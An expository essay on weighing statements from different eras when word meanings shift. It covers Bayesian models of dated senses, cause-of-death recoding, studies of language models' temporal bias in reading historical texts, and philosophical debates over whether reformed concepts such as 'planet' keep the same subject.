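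Often the only surviving figure is the prevalence under the old definition. If a report says that 20% of people had a systolic pressure above 140, and the distribution was normal with a standard deviation of 18, then about 39% were above 130. That share would be 50% if the standard deviation were 12, and 33% if it were 25.

Using the old and new methods side by side helps show how much the change in method affects the result, as when statisticians code the same deaths under two sets of cause-of-death codes. India's 2011–12 household survey asked about consumption using both the old method, which covered the last 30 days for all goods, and a new one, which used different periods for different goods. According to the Press Information Bureau's *India’s Poverty Story Transformed* (2025), switching to the new method lowered the estimated poverty rate for that year from 22.9% to 16.2%. The World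 Bank used this comparison to adjust its earlier estimates.

India's 2022–23 survey used only the new method and also changed the questionnaire, the number of visits and the way it selected households. The 2011–12 overlap between the two methods cannot correct for these later changes. The Center for Global Development's *India Has Reduced Poverty. The Question Is: By How Much?* accepts that poverty fell but argues that the redesign leaves the size of the fall uncertain. It also notes that other data suggest a smaller fall.

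## How should statements from different eras be combined as evidence?

The World Bank could adjust India's older poverty estimates because one survey had asked about consumption in both the old way and the new way. Old books rarely include measurements made both ways. If older authors give one number and newer authors another, a reader has to decide how much weight to give each, and just adding up the evidence can leave the reader very confident in a wrong answer.

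### Twenty records against five

Suppose a reader has 20 older records whose authors state that there are nine planets, and five newer ones whose authors state that there are eight. Each author worked independently and gives the right number 95% of the time and the other number 5% of the time. The reader initially considers eight and nine equally likely.

An author is $0.95/0.05 = 19$ times as likely to write "nine" if the true number is nine. Each "nine" therefore multiplies the odds on nine by 19, and each "eight" divides them by 19:

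$$\frac{P(\text{nine} \mid \text{records})}{P(\text{eight} \mid \text{records})} = \frac{19^{20}}{19^{5}} = 19^{15} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{19}$$

The reader becomes practically certain that there are nine planets, only because the collection holds more old books than new ones. A bigger collection makes this worse. With 200 older records and 50 newer ones, the odds rise to $19^{150}$.

The result also depends heavily on whether the authors were independent. If all 20 older authors copied the same list, their records count as one, and the odds become $19^4$, or about 130,000 to 1, in favour of eight. This result agrees with today's textbooks, but it treats the older authors as mistaken, when they may have been right in their own sense of "planet".

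### A variable for each dated sense

The calculation goes wrong because it makes all 25 records bear on one variable, "the number of planets". The alternative is to give each dated sense its own variable, where a dated sense is the meaning a term had in a given community at a given time. Let $N_m$ be the number of planets in sense $m$. If record $i$ has wording $r_i$, date $t_i$ and author $a_i$, then

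$$P(r_i \mid N, t_i, a_i) = \sum_m P(m \mid t_i, a_i)\; P(r_i \mid N_m)$$

The first factor is the probability that this author, writing at this date, used sense $m$. The second is the probability that the author would write this number, given the true number in that sense.

If every older author used the 1990 sense and every newer author used the 2006 sense, the odds are $19^{20}$ to 1 that there are nine planets in the 1990 sense, and $19^5$ to 1, or about 2.5 million to 1, that there are eight in the 2006 sense. Both groups can be right, and neither group's records weaken the other's.

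The method tolerates some doubt about who used which sense. If each newer author had a 10% chance of still using the 1990 sense, a newer "eight" would favour eight by a factor of 17.2 instead of 19:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05}{0.05} = 17.2$$

Five such records still give odds of about 1.5 million to 1, but the method depends on knowing the dates. If each sense had a 50% chance in every record, whatever its date, the 25 records would be about four times less probable under two senses than under a single number with five mistakes.

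Separate variables also waste information, because the older records no longer count as evidence about the 2006 sense. Someone who has an old list of nine planets, and knows that the new definition excludes only Pluto from it, can work out that there are eight in the new sense. The variables therefore need to be linked, and finding the links is often the hard part.

### "Super intelligence" before and after September 2026

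For some words, knowing the date of a statement is not enough to determine the meaning. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order applies to official documents and communications. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that AI developers typically use the term for a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities.

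In an agency press release from November 2026, the sentence "Our staff use superintelligence every day" probably means that the staff use chatbots, which may well be true. In an essay that an AI developer published on the same day, it would be a startling claim. The date matters as well as the author, because the same agency would have meant something different in August. Giella reports that some agencies kept saying "AI" after the order, so an agency document that doesn't mention superintelligence may still be about the same technology.

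A system that pooled all these sentences under one variable, "superintelligence exists", would find a burst of confident official statements from October 2026 onwards. It might infer that somebody had made a technical breakthrough that autumn.

The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in November 2026 that the order changed the agencies' vocabulary without changing the legal definition of AI. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey describes the existing legal definitions as unchanged "for now", and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition. The accord on super intelligence that technology executives signed with the White House on the day of the order is perhaps the hardest text to interpret, because the people who signed it ordinarily use the term in different senses.

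### Error, a changed world or a changed meaning

In the planet example, the five authors who wrote "eight" are also the five most recent. If the date made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 53,130. Something must have changed. It could be the meaning of "planet", but the older authors might instead have shared a mistake that somebody later corrected, or the world might have changed.

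| | Shared error | Changed world | Changed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Humans have 48 chromosomes", until 1956 | "There are two German states", until 1990 | "There are nine planets", until 2006 |
| Later authors on the earlier period | The old claim was false then too | The old claim was true then | The old claim was true as people then used the word |
| Older and newer descriptions of the same things | Conflict | Differ because the things changed | Agree |

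Later authors' statements about an earlier period are useful for identifying changes in the world. For example, historians still write that there were two German states in 1989. Such statements are less useful for telling errors from changes in meaning, because a modern astronomer may write that the Sun had eight planets in 1990, as if the older textbooks had been wrong.

Descriptions that avoid a disputed word are more helpful for combining statements from different eras, because they show whether the statements disagree about the facts. Biologists before 1956 miscounted human chromosomes under the microscope, so their counts conflict with later ones. Astronomers in 1990 and in 2026 give nearly the same mass and orbit for Pluto, although it was reclassified as a dwarf planet in 2006.

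Allowing for changed meanings too freely is risky, because almost any false statement is true in some invented sense. Someone could define a 1940 sense of "chromosome" in which humans have 48, but nothing else biologists wrote in 1940 supports that sense. The 1990 sense of "planet", by contrast, also explains lists, museum displays and sentences about Pluto that have nothing to do with counting. A new sense should therefore start with a low probability, which should rise only if the sense explains more than the one disagreement.

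### Dates in the Predictor's records

The Predictor's training data would supply some of what this calculation needs, because most texts would become communication acts with a source and a date. The probability of each sense could then depend on both. Bengio and colleagues also restrict their causal models so that a later event can't cause an earlier one. The August 2006 vote can therefore help explain why a 2026 textbook lists eight planets, but not why a 1990 textbook lists nine.

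The design can also represent dated senses of a word. "There are nine planets, as astronomers used the word in 1990" is a valid statement, so it would have its own statement-variable. But the textbook contains only "There are nine planets", which makes it difficult to connect the textbook to that variable.

Somebody still has to work out how many senses a word has had and which each author used. Dates may also mislead, because a publisher can reprint a 1950 textbook in 2010 without changing a word.

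### How historians read old claims

Historians have long argued about how far to use present knowledge when they read old texts. In 1931 Herbert Butterfield attacked "Whig" history, which judges people in the past by how much they helped to bring about the present. In 1969 Quentin Skinner proposed a stricter rule, that historians should not say a person meant something which that person could never have been brought to accept as a correct description of what they meant. Under this rule, nobody should write that Joseph Priestley claimed to have found oxygen, since he defended phlogiston until he died.

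David Hull replied in 1979 with a defence of "presentism". Historians have to write in a language their readers understand, and they often need modern knowledge to explain what happened. For example, a mouse that Priestley put into his new gas lived much longer than he expected, and the historian's best explanation is that the gas was oxygen.

I think Skinner and Hull are less far apart than they sound.

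Skinner's rule is about what Priestley meant, and Hull's defence is about why he saw what he saw. Someone using an old text as evidence needs to answer both questions, starting with the meaning.

Recorded causes of death are harder to match to modern diseases. London's official death figures for 1665 list 68,596 deaths from plague, 4,808 from "consumption and tissick" and 2,614 from "teeth and worms". "Consumption" often meant tuberculosis, but it also covered other wasting illnesses. "Teeth" meant that an infant had died while teething, and no modern disease corresponds to it.

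Andrew Cunningham argued in 2002 that people in the past died of whatever their contemporaries said they died of, and that modern diagnoses of them are mistaken in principle. Bruno Latour had gone further in 1998, claiming that the pharaoh Ramses II could not have died of tuberculosis because nobody identified the bacillus until 1882. Most doctors would reply that bacteria can kill people who don't know they exist. That seems right, but it doesn't make diagnoses from old descriptions reliable. Thucydides described the symptoms of the plague of Athens in detail, yet scholars have variously identified it as smallpox, typhus, measles and several other diseases.

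Physical evidence can sometimes show what an old word referred to. In 2016 researchers reported DNA from the plague bacterium in the teeth of several people buried in London around 1665. This is strong evidence that "plague" in the city's records often referred to the disease that now has that name, though it can't show that all 68,596 people recorded as dying of plague had it.

In *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026) describe what researchers should do before turning old texts into data. They should place the source in its time and region, consider the author's aims and social position, and trace how the text came together and where it has gaps. Checking it against other sources with similar content may also help. For the London figures, this means knowing that parish searchers, usually poor older women with no medical training,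 reported the causes of death, and that families had reason to hide plague because the authorities shut up infected houses.

### Coding the same deaths twice

Modern death statistics have a similar problem, but statisticians can often measure its size. In 1999 the United States switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). To link the two, the National Center for Health Statistics took death certificates from 1996 and coded the same deaths under both. The comparability ratio for a cause of death is

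$$C = \frac{\text{deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10}}{\text{deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-9}}$$

Multiplying an older count by $C$ estimates what it would have been under the newer classification.

| Cause | Deaths in 1998, ICD-9 | Ratio | 1998 deaths, adjusted to ICD-10 | Deaths in 1999, ICD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 91,871 | 0.698 | about 64,100 | 63,730 |
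| Alzheimer's disease | 22,725 | 1.554 | about 35,300 | 44,536 |
| Heart disease | 724,859 | 0.986 | about 714,600 | 725,192 |

Deaths from influenza and pneumonia seem to fall by 31% in a year, but the adjusted fall is under 1%. The difference is mainly due to a new coding rule that more often treats pneumonia as a consequence of another illness on the certificate. Deaths from Alzheimer's disease seem to rise by 96%, but the adjusted rise is 26%, so the change of classification explains most of the increase. Some of the rest may come from doctors writing "Alzheimer's disease" on certificates more often, which a comparability ratio can't detect because it is calculated from what the certificates already contain.

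A ratio also describes totals, not individual deaths. A ratio of 1 could mean that no deaths changed category, or that equal numbers moved in and out. Because the ratio comes from deaths in 1996, it is less reliable for years with a different mix of ages and illnesses. Nobody can calculate one for London in 1665, because no one wrote the certificates that a modern coder would need.

### Six models read five centuries of weather

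Language models could read far more old text than historians can, if they read it correctly. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) tested whether they do, using weather reports mostly in German, with some in French and Latin. Climate historians had already rated each month's temperature from −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm), relative to a local historical baseline. The study gave six models 702 quotations from 1500 to 2000 and asked them for the rating.

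Relative to the experts' ratings, those of all six models drifted warmer over time. All six rated months from the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries too cold, and most rated later months too warm. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.33 points too low for the 1500s and 1.01 points too high for 1900–1949, so its ratings show 1.3 points more warming between these two periods than the experts' do.

To find out whether the models were reacting to the dates in the quotations, Creanga and Dinu replaced every four-digit year with a placeholder, removed phrases such as "Anno Domini", and retested four of the models.

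| Model | Drift in points per century | Drift without dates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.34 | +0.35 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| Kimi-K2.6-Fast | +0.26 | – |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | +0.25 | +0.30 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | +0.20 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.13 | +0.12 |

The drift hardly changed. Creanga and Dinu take this as a sign that the models apply present-day assumptions to old texts, regardless of the dates in them. But an assumption that affected every quotation equally would shift all the ratings by a similar amount, whereas the ratings were too cold for early months and too warm for later ones. Something else in the quotations must vary with time. The models may have inferred the period from the spelling, two-digit years or the format of later statistical reports.

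The words may also have changed meaning. Creanga and Dinu note that what counted as a severe frost or a mild winter could have shifted between 1550 and 1950, but they leave this for future work. If chroniclers in 1550 wrote of "terrible cold" where a newspaper in 1950 would have written "chilly", a model that read both in the modern sense would rate the older months too cold. Removing the dates would not correct this, and it would take away information that a careful reader could use to choose the right sense.

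Creanga and Dinu's choice of quotations may also have contributed to the drift. Their sample from before 1900 had equal numbers of cold, neutral and warm months, but their later sample did not. This can't fully explain the drift, because Gemini's average error rose from −0.27 in the 1700s to +0.46 in 1800–1849, and both samples were balanced. The drift accounts for only 1% to 5% of the variation in the models' errors, and none of the six models was among the strongest of late 2026.

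Still, the usual checks could easily miss it. On quotations from the twentieth century, Gemini's ratings correlated with the experts' about as well as those of a simple program that weighs individual words (0.32 for both), but its average error was nearly twice as large. Gemini rated January 1942, a month of ice jams, at +2.5, while the experts rated it at −3. Showing Gemini three similar examples from before 1850 reduced its average error from 1.72 to 1.44 points, still well above the simple program's 0.90.

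### Correcting a model with a sample

Johansen and colleagues found a similar problem in seventeenth-century English books. They had GPT-5.5 label 200 paragraphs for six emotions and for irony, and independently labelled the same paragraphs by hand. The model matched the researchers' labels 94% of the time on the emotions, but most paragraphs don't express any given emotion, so a model can score well by usually answering "no". Its F1 score, which also penalises missed cases, was only 0.69 overall and 0.60 for irony. The researchers concede they had no advance proof that their own labels were better, though a close reading of two paragraphs supported their labels.

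Their remedy resembles a comparability study. Experts label a random sample that the model has also labelled, and the average difference between the two corrects the model's result for everything else. Let $\bar f_{\text{rest}}$ be the average of the model's labels for the texts that the experts have not labelled, and let $\bar f_{\text{sample}}$ and $\bar y_{\text{sample}}$ be the averages of the model's and the experts' labels for the sample. The corrected average is

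$$\bar f_{\text{rest}} - \left(\bar f_{\text{sample}} - \bar y_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

They tried a version of this on the incomes of 3,271 taxpayers in Stockholm in 1920, using a program that guessed each person's sex from their name. The guesses gave a wage gap between men and women of 0.71 on a logarithmic scale, and the true gap was 0.82. Looking up the true sex of 326 randomly chosen people brought the estimate to 0.81.

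When evidence comes from several eras, the sample has to show how the error changes over time. Subtracting Gemini's overall average error of 0.55 points from every weather rating would leave the false warming of 1.3 points unchanged. The experts also have to agree on which sense of a word they are labelling. If they use the modern sense of "irony" for a seventeenth-century sermon, the correction will apply that sense to the whole collection.

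### Writing like the past

A good reader of old texts should also know what an author of a given time and background was likely to write. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 866 questions built from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question comes with a description of the context, such as the date, the kind of book and the author's occupation.

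One question asks how the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have judged, in 1922, the British politician Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. Basu gave the credit to Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. One of the wrong answers credits Macaulay and comes from an 1882 report by the colonial government. Both answers come from authentic historical views, so an answer can sound old and still be wrong.

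In one version of the test, models write their own answers and another model compares them with the originals. Scores run from 0 to 100, but on many of the writing questions a genuine answer from the period would average only about 90.

| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing for a given context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
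| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4, given the wrong contexts | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

GPT-5.4 did worse in every category when Underwood and colleagues swapped the descriptions between questions, and its writing score fell by nearly 14 points. So the model does use information about date and author. Recent models also match the target period closely. A program trained to date prose usually placed GPT-6's answers within four years of the target. But recent models tend to exaggerate, making Victorian characters say "thee" and "thou" too often and the women too pious.

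Combining evidence requires estimating the probability that a given author would have written a given sentence, which is a different task from imitation. Another version of the test measures this directly by checking whether a model gives the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Underwood and colleagues could run it only on models with downloadable weights. Talkie, which was trained only on old texts, ranked highest, but its base version picked the authentic answer in only 39.5% of the fill-in questions and 24.9% of the writing questions. Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model, scored 10.8% and 8.8%, partly because it gave modern-sounding answers higher probabilities than genuine ones.

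### Models trained only on old texts

Talkie is a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before about 1930. Such a model can't apply a later meaning to an old word if that meaning never appeared in its training text. Prompting a modern model to answer as if the year were 1930 is less reliable, because later knowledge still affects its answers.

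*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) went further back with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on texts from 1700 to 1913. The answers in its chat training were restricted to words from the old source passages and a short list of function words. Training on old texts does seem to help such models with old prose. When a modern model rewrote questions about everyday activities in an older style, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of the modern Qwen3-4B fell from 66% to 54%. Qwen3-4B was still ahead, which shows how much ability models like TypewriterLM lose by learning from so little text.

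TypewriterLM's training texts were filtered to exclude those from after 1913, but the model had still learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced this to a probable source, a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. The library catalogue gave the series' start date, so volumes from after 1913 passed the filter. The same mistake in a Predictor's records would attach the wrong dated senses to a whole series of books.

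A cutoff date also doesn't give a model a single point of view. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM to define nine words that changed meaning during the Industrial Revolution. It defined a "train" as a set of cars behind a locomotive, but a "coach" as a vehicle with two horses, and "matches" as the act of matching, with no mention of lighting a fire. They call this exploration preliminary, and a different prompt might bring out other senses. Still, it suggests that a model trained on two centuries of text has learned a mixture of senses rather than the usage of 1913.

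Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, say that talking to a model trained only on text from before a cutoff date doesn't establish what people at the time believed, because the surviving texts are a selective record. For dating the senses of words, a series of models with cutoffs a decade or two apart would be more useful than a single model, because researchers could see when a new sense first appeared. But each model would then have to learn from a smaller share of an already small supply of old text.

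## Is a question asked with a reformed concept still the same question?

Keeping each dated sense separate protects the evidence, but it doesn't settle what to tell someone who asked a question before one of its words changed meaning. This is especially awkward when somebody has changed the concept on purpose because they think the old one was bad and the new one will give better answers. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering. Landes and Reuter (2025), in *Conceptual Revision in Action*, describe four steps: describe the concept people have, judge whether it falls short, design a better one, and get people to use it.

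### A new definition of misogyny

In her 2018 book *Down Girl*, the philosopher Kate Manne proposed a new definition of misogyny. She understood the usual definition to describe a trait of individuals, mostly men, who hate women in general simply because they are women. Her definition instead covers the hostile forces that girls and women face in a society because they are girls and women, and that serve to enforce a patriarchal order.

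The answer to "Can there be misogyny in a town where nobody hates women?" is no on the old definition but yes on Manne's, because employers and neighbours may punish women who don't behave as expected without hating anybody. Someone who asked the question in 2000 and hears "yes" today could reasonably object that they had asked about hatred.

### Strawson's objection

P. F. Strawson made this sort of complaint in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who had recommended replacing inexact everyday concepts with exact ones. Strawson compared this to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart. His objection can take the form of an argument:

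1. A philosophical question in everyday words is about the everyday concepts that those words express.
2. Someone who replaces one of these concepts changes the subject.
3. An answer on a different subject does not answer the question.
4. So an answer that uses the new concept leaves the original question unanswered.

In *Why Conceptual Engineers Should Not Worry About Topics*, Koch (2021) points out that the first premise depends on Strawson's view of philosophy. Strawson thought philosophers should describe the concepts people already have, as a grammarian describes the rules speakers already follow. Carnap saw concepts as tools, so he had no reason to accept this.

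Philosophers have continued to raise the objection since that disagreement. Sally Haslanger, who proposed in 2000 to define women partly by their subordinate social position, worried that projects like hers might answer questions nobody had asked. Belleri (2021), in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, imagines a philosopher who asks whether free will is compatible with determinism. The philosopher first uses "free will" to mean the capacity to do otherwise, then redefines it as being the sole source of one's actions, and concludes that free will and determinism are compatible. Even if that is correct, it doesn't tell us whether anyone could have done otherwise if determinism is true.

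### What might stay the same

Many philosophers accept that a reform should keep the same subject, and argue that some reforms do. Herman Cappelen thinks that topics are coarser than meanings, so a word's intension and extension can change while the topic stays the same. He bases this on how people report what others say. Suppose two people say "Serena is strong", one comparing her with tennis players and the other with celebrities. A third person can truthfully report that both said Serena is strong. Similarly, we can use "salad" to report what people said about salad in the eighteenth century, although the word's extension has changed since then.

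Whether two people "said the same" depends on why someone is asking. Belleri compares two definitions of torture. A United Nations convention of 1984 covers severe suffering inflicted to get information or to punish, while a US Justice Department memo of 2002 required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent loss of a bodily function. If a prisoner's organs failed, officials using either definition would write "The prisoner was tortured", and a journalist could report that they agreed. But the journalist could also insist that the officials had said different things, because they would have contradicted each other if the organs had not failed. Cappelen accepts that people can dispute in this way whether the topic is the same, so his test can't settle the cases in which they disagree.

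Haslanger and others look to a concept's function. In her view, "family" still helps people keep track of how others organise domestic life, including intimacy, raising children and sharing property, even though it now covers more kinds of household. Jennifer Nado thinks that sameness of function is enough even where the subject has changed. When chemists replaced "phlogiston" with "oxygen", they changed the subject, but the new concept did the old one's job of explaining burning, which an unrelated concept such as "carburettor" could not have done.

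But a function can be described broadly or narrowly. Belleri notes that until the late twentieth century, people in Western countries used "family" to keep track of domestic life under laws centred on marriage between men and women. If the description includes those laws, the function has changed. Koch adds that some functions, such as helping to maintain racist oppression, are not worth keeping.

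Sarah Sawyer's account separates concepts from the meanings of words. A kind or property in the world fixes the concept, while the community's beliefs about it fix the word's meaning, so the meaning can change without changing the concept. "Meat" once meant solid food in general. If people from two eras argued over whether apples are meat, they would stop as soon as they learned this. "Rape", by contrast, once excluded nonconsensual sex within marriage. Sawyer holds that such acts were rape even when people did not recognise it, so someone who denied it then and someone who asserts it now really disagree.

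Mamin, in *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration*, replies that the contrast depends on people's interests. If vegetarians campaigned to make "meat" mean food in general again and butchers resisted, explaining the word's history wouldn't end the argument. Sawyer could answer that they would be arguing about what to call meat, not about apples. A more serious problem is that her account requires a single kind behind the word, which is plausible for "water" but much less so for "planet".

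Mamin agrees with Strawson that conceptual engineers replace concepts, but argues that the old and new concepts can refer to the same thing. The idea comes from Andreas Bartels's work on physics. Newton's concept of mass applied only to material bodies, whereas Einstein's also applies to black holes. For ordinary bodies the two give nearly the same results, so the old concept is embedded in the new one. On this view, Newtonians were already referring to what we call mass, and the extension of our concept is the best available estimate of what they were referring to. Mamin likewise argues that people who once applied the word "marriage" only to a man and a woman were referring to something that includes same-sex couples.

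Conservatives would say that the new concept of marriage is mistaken. Mamin replies that there is a fact about who is right, but a theory of conceptual change can't reveal it. So someone has to decide that a reform is correct before they can know that it kept the same subject. Even "mass" is a less straightforward case than it looks if Field is right that Newton's word had no single definite referent.

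In a later paper, *‘You’re changing the subject’*, Belleri argues that the appeals to topics, functions and Sawyer's concepts all fail for the same reason: neither side can win until they agree on how precise the subject has to be. If Mia says "The leaves are green" and means olive-green, she is strictly talking about olive-green leaves and loosely about green ones. Defenders of a reform can nearly always find a loose subject that has stayed the same, and critics can nearly always find a strict one that has changed.

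### Is it so bad to change the subject?

Koch thinks conceptual engineers should stop worrying about topics altogether. He imagines two philosophers, Andy and David, who persuade almost everyone to count information stored on easily accessible devices as part of what a person believes. Then Susan produces a theory of concepts which shows that they have replaced the concept of belief instead of revising it. Koch says this would not weaken their reasons for using the new concept.

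Koch also uses Manne's proposal to show that a demand for continuity can exclude good ideas. Reporting that "Manne claims that misogyny is a social force rather than a character trait" would be misleading, because in the old sense of the word, misogyny *is* a character trait, and she doesn't deny it. The proposal therefore fails Cappelen's test, but it could still be worth adopting if it identifies something people need to think about. Whether to keep the old word is then a practical matter. Keeping it risks confusion, but it may also draw attention to what Manne wants people to notice.

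This is a convincing argument about which concepts to adopt. But the person who asked about the town in 2000 was not choosing a concept, and still wants to know whether "yes" answers their question.

Knoll (2020), in *Verbal disputes and topic continuity*, is more open about this cost. People who use an old and a new concept under one name may have a merely verbal dispute, where they seem to disagree but only mean different things. Knoll argues that no existing account of topic continuity removes this danger, and that such accounts make these disputes easier to overlook. Knoll instead proposes accepting that conceptual engineers change topics and asking whether the change is for the better. In *Topics, disputes and ‘going meta’* (2021), Knoll defends this simpler view against Sawyer's, partly by pointing out that people can move from arguing about a thing to arguing about the word for it.

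### What the questioner wanted to know

Belleri and Kocurek both give more weight to what the person asking is trying to find out. A child who asks "Do fish lay eggs?" wants an answer in the accepted sense of "fish". Belleri calls this a semantically conservative inquiry and grants that Strawson's objection applies to it. The astronomers who asked "What is a planet?" in 2006 were conducting a semantically progressive inquiry, because they were ready to change the word's meaning to reach a better answer. A change of meaning was an expected result, and their inquiry remained the same one because they were still pursuing their original goal.

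Kocurek, in *What Topic Continuity Problem?*, makes the idea more exact using the philosopher David Lewis's model of topics. A topic $T$ divides all possible worlds into cells, and worlds in the same cell agree on everything to do with the topic. A proposition $A$, understood as the set of worlds where it is true, is on topic if it is made up of whole cells:

$$A = \bigcup_{C \in S} C \quad \text{for some } S \subseteq T$$

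If the topic is the weather, "It is raining" is on topic but "Aliens have invaded" is not, because two worlds can have the same weather even if aliens have invaded only one of them.

Now take the topic "Which definition should 'planet' have?" Each cell contains the worlds in which the word has one particular definition. A proposal to give it the 2006 definition fills exactly one cell, so it is on topic although it replaces the old concept. If astronomers were instead discussing what to call the *old* definition, "Call it 'classical planet'" would be on topic, and a new definition of "planet" would not. Replacing a concept therefore changes the subject in some discussions and not in others. (A proposal can also be on topic and terrible. Kocurek's example is suggesting an active volcano when friends ask where to have dinner.)

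A critic can object that people who ask "What is knowledge?" or "What is a planet?" usually want facts, not proposals about words. Kocurek accepts that both readings exist. A child with a worksheet who asks what a planet is wants the facts under the word's current meaning, but an astronomer may use the same words to open a debate about that meaning, so the wording alone doesn't show which question someone is asking.

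McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, doubt that topic continuity is a single thing. Reforming a concept can preserve or disrupt communication, what the word represents (including whatever mattered to its users), and the inferences people draw with it. They propose that people's interests in a given discussion should determine how much each of these matters and how much continuity is enough.

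McPherson and Plunkett use the example of Peter Railton's proposal that what is good for a person is, roughly, what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want them to want. Suppose people could adopt this definition without misunderstanding, but "good" would no longer guide their decisions as it does now. Those who use the word mainly to decide what to do would say that Railton had changed the topic, while those who use it mainly to settle matters with others might disagree. One worry is that someone who likes the racist inferences attached to a word could insist that a reform preserve them. McPherson and Plunkett answer that continuity of topic is only one consideration, so this person could at most show that the reform changes the topic, and it might still be a good reform.

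### Trying to change what people think a planet is

All this assumes that people take up the reformed concept. Landes and Reuter tried to get people to do so for "planet" and "dinosaur". Many people still think of Pluto as a planet and of dinosaurs as extinct, while astronomers exclude Pluto and palaeontologists count birds as dinosaurs.

In December 2022, Landes and Reuter recruited 1,091 adults online in Britain and the United States. Of these, 730 read one explanation of either why Pluto is not a planet or why birds are dinosaurs, as a text of about 200 words or a longer version with pictures. The other 361 read nothing. The readers could then take what looked like an unrelated survey, usually within a few hours and at most about three days later. People who know what an experiment is about tend to give the answers they think the researchers want, so Landes and Reuter posted the survey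 from a different account, changed its appearance and hid the important question among four others, on subjects such as Taylor Swift. After excluding 12 people who guessed the purpose, they had results from 548 readers.

Each person got one of three tasks. The table gives the p-values for the difference between readers and non-readers:

| Task | "Planet" | "Dinosaur" |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of four things are planets or dinosaurs (including Pluto or a seagull) | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
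| Complete "Pluto is ..." or "Dinosaurs are ..." | 0.003 | 0.089 |
| List three features of Pluto or of dinosaurs | 0.005 | 0.38 |

Readers classified both Pluto and the seagull more like scientists do. In the two open-ended tasks, readers were about 20 percentage points less likely to call Pluto a planet, but not clearly less likely to call dinosaurs extinct. Landes and Reuter conclude that readers revised "planet" but not "dinosaur".

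They suggest several reasons for the difference, and in November 2024 they asked another 180 people about some of them. Familiarity seems the most plausible explanation, since 49% already agreed that Pluto is technically not a planet, whereas only 16% agreed that eagles are technically dinosaurs. Similarity is a less persuasive explanation. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated Pluto's similarity to a typical planet at 0.45 and an eagle's similarity to a typical dinosaur at −1.17. Birds may seem too unlike dinosaurs to be included, but Pluto's similarity to other planets should make it harder to exclude. People may also find it easier to shrink a concept than to expand it, but the follow-up gave no clear result on that.

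The tasks may also have differed in how well they could detect a change in understanding. Someone who fully accepts that birds are dinosaurs may still write "extinct" after "Dinosaurs are", because *Tyrannosaurus* comes to mind first. Each comparison involved only about 90 readers and 60 non-readers, so the experiment could have missed a modest change in how readers understood "dinosaur".

One could object that the readers learned a new fact about Pluto and kept their old concept. Landes and Reuter reply that a concept consists of what comes to mind quickly and in any context. So someone may know that France's longest land border is with Brazil, because of French Guiana, without thinking of Brazil when they hear "France". The open-ended tasks test what comes to mind, so they are better evidence of a changed concept than the classification task. Philosophers who tie concepts to reference would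 not accept this measure. Landes and Reuter also allow that some readers may now have two concepts, as people do for "fruit", which includes tomatoes in botany but not in the kitchen. These readers could ask a question with one concept and accept an answer that uses the other.

### "Is Pluto a planet?", asked twice

Suppose a pupil asked "Is Pluto a planet?" in 1990 and the teacher said yes. Another pupil asks the same question in 2026, and the teacher says no, using the definition of 2006. The positions differ on whether this "no" also answers the first pupil's question:

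| Position | Does the "no" of 2026 answer the question of 1990? |
|---|---|
| Strawson's objection | No, because the concept has changed |
| Cappelen | Yes, if we can report that both pupils asked whether Pluto is a planet |
| Sameness of function | Yes if the function is to pick out the Sun's main companions, no if it is to pick out the large round ones |
| Sawyer | Yes, if one kind lay behind "planet" all along |
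| Mamin | Yes, if the 2006 concept gives a better grasp of what planets are |
| Koch | It makes no difference to whether the new definition is a good one |
| Knoll | Perhaps not, but the change may have been worthwhile |
| Belleri and Kocurek | No if the first pupil wanted the accepted meaning, yes if the pupil was asking what should count as a planet |
| McPherson and Plunkett | It depends on which kinds of continuity matter in the discussion |

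If Sawyer's or Mamin's condition holds, the 1990 teacher was wrong. That verdict would be fair if astronomers had since discovered what planets really are, but the 2006 vote looks more like a decision than a discovery. The case for saying that earlier speakers were wrong is much stronger when they denied that a husband could rape his wife, because it is hard to believe that a change in usage made such acts rape.

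Belleri and Kocurek give the most convincing account of the two pupils. A pupil filling in a worksheet in 1990 wanted to know whether Pluto was a planet as people then used the word. If that meant being large, round and in orbit around the Sun, then "Pluto has not cleared its orbit" is off topic in Kocurek's sense, because Pluto could be equally large and round either way. An astronomer who asked the same question in 1990 to challenge the usual list of planets did get an answer in 2006.

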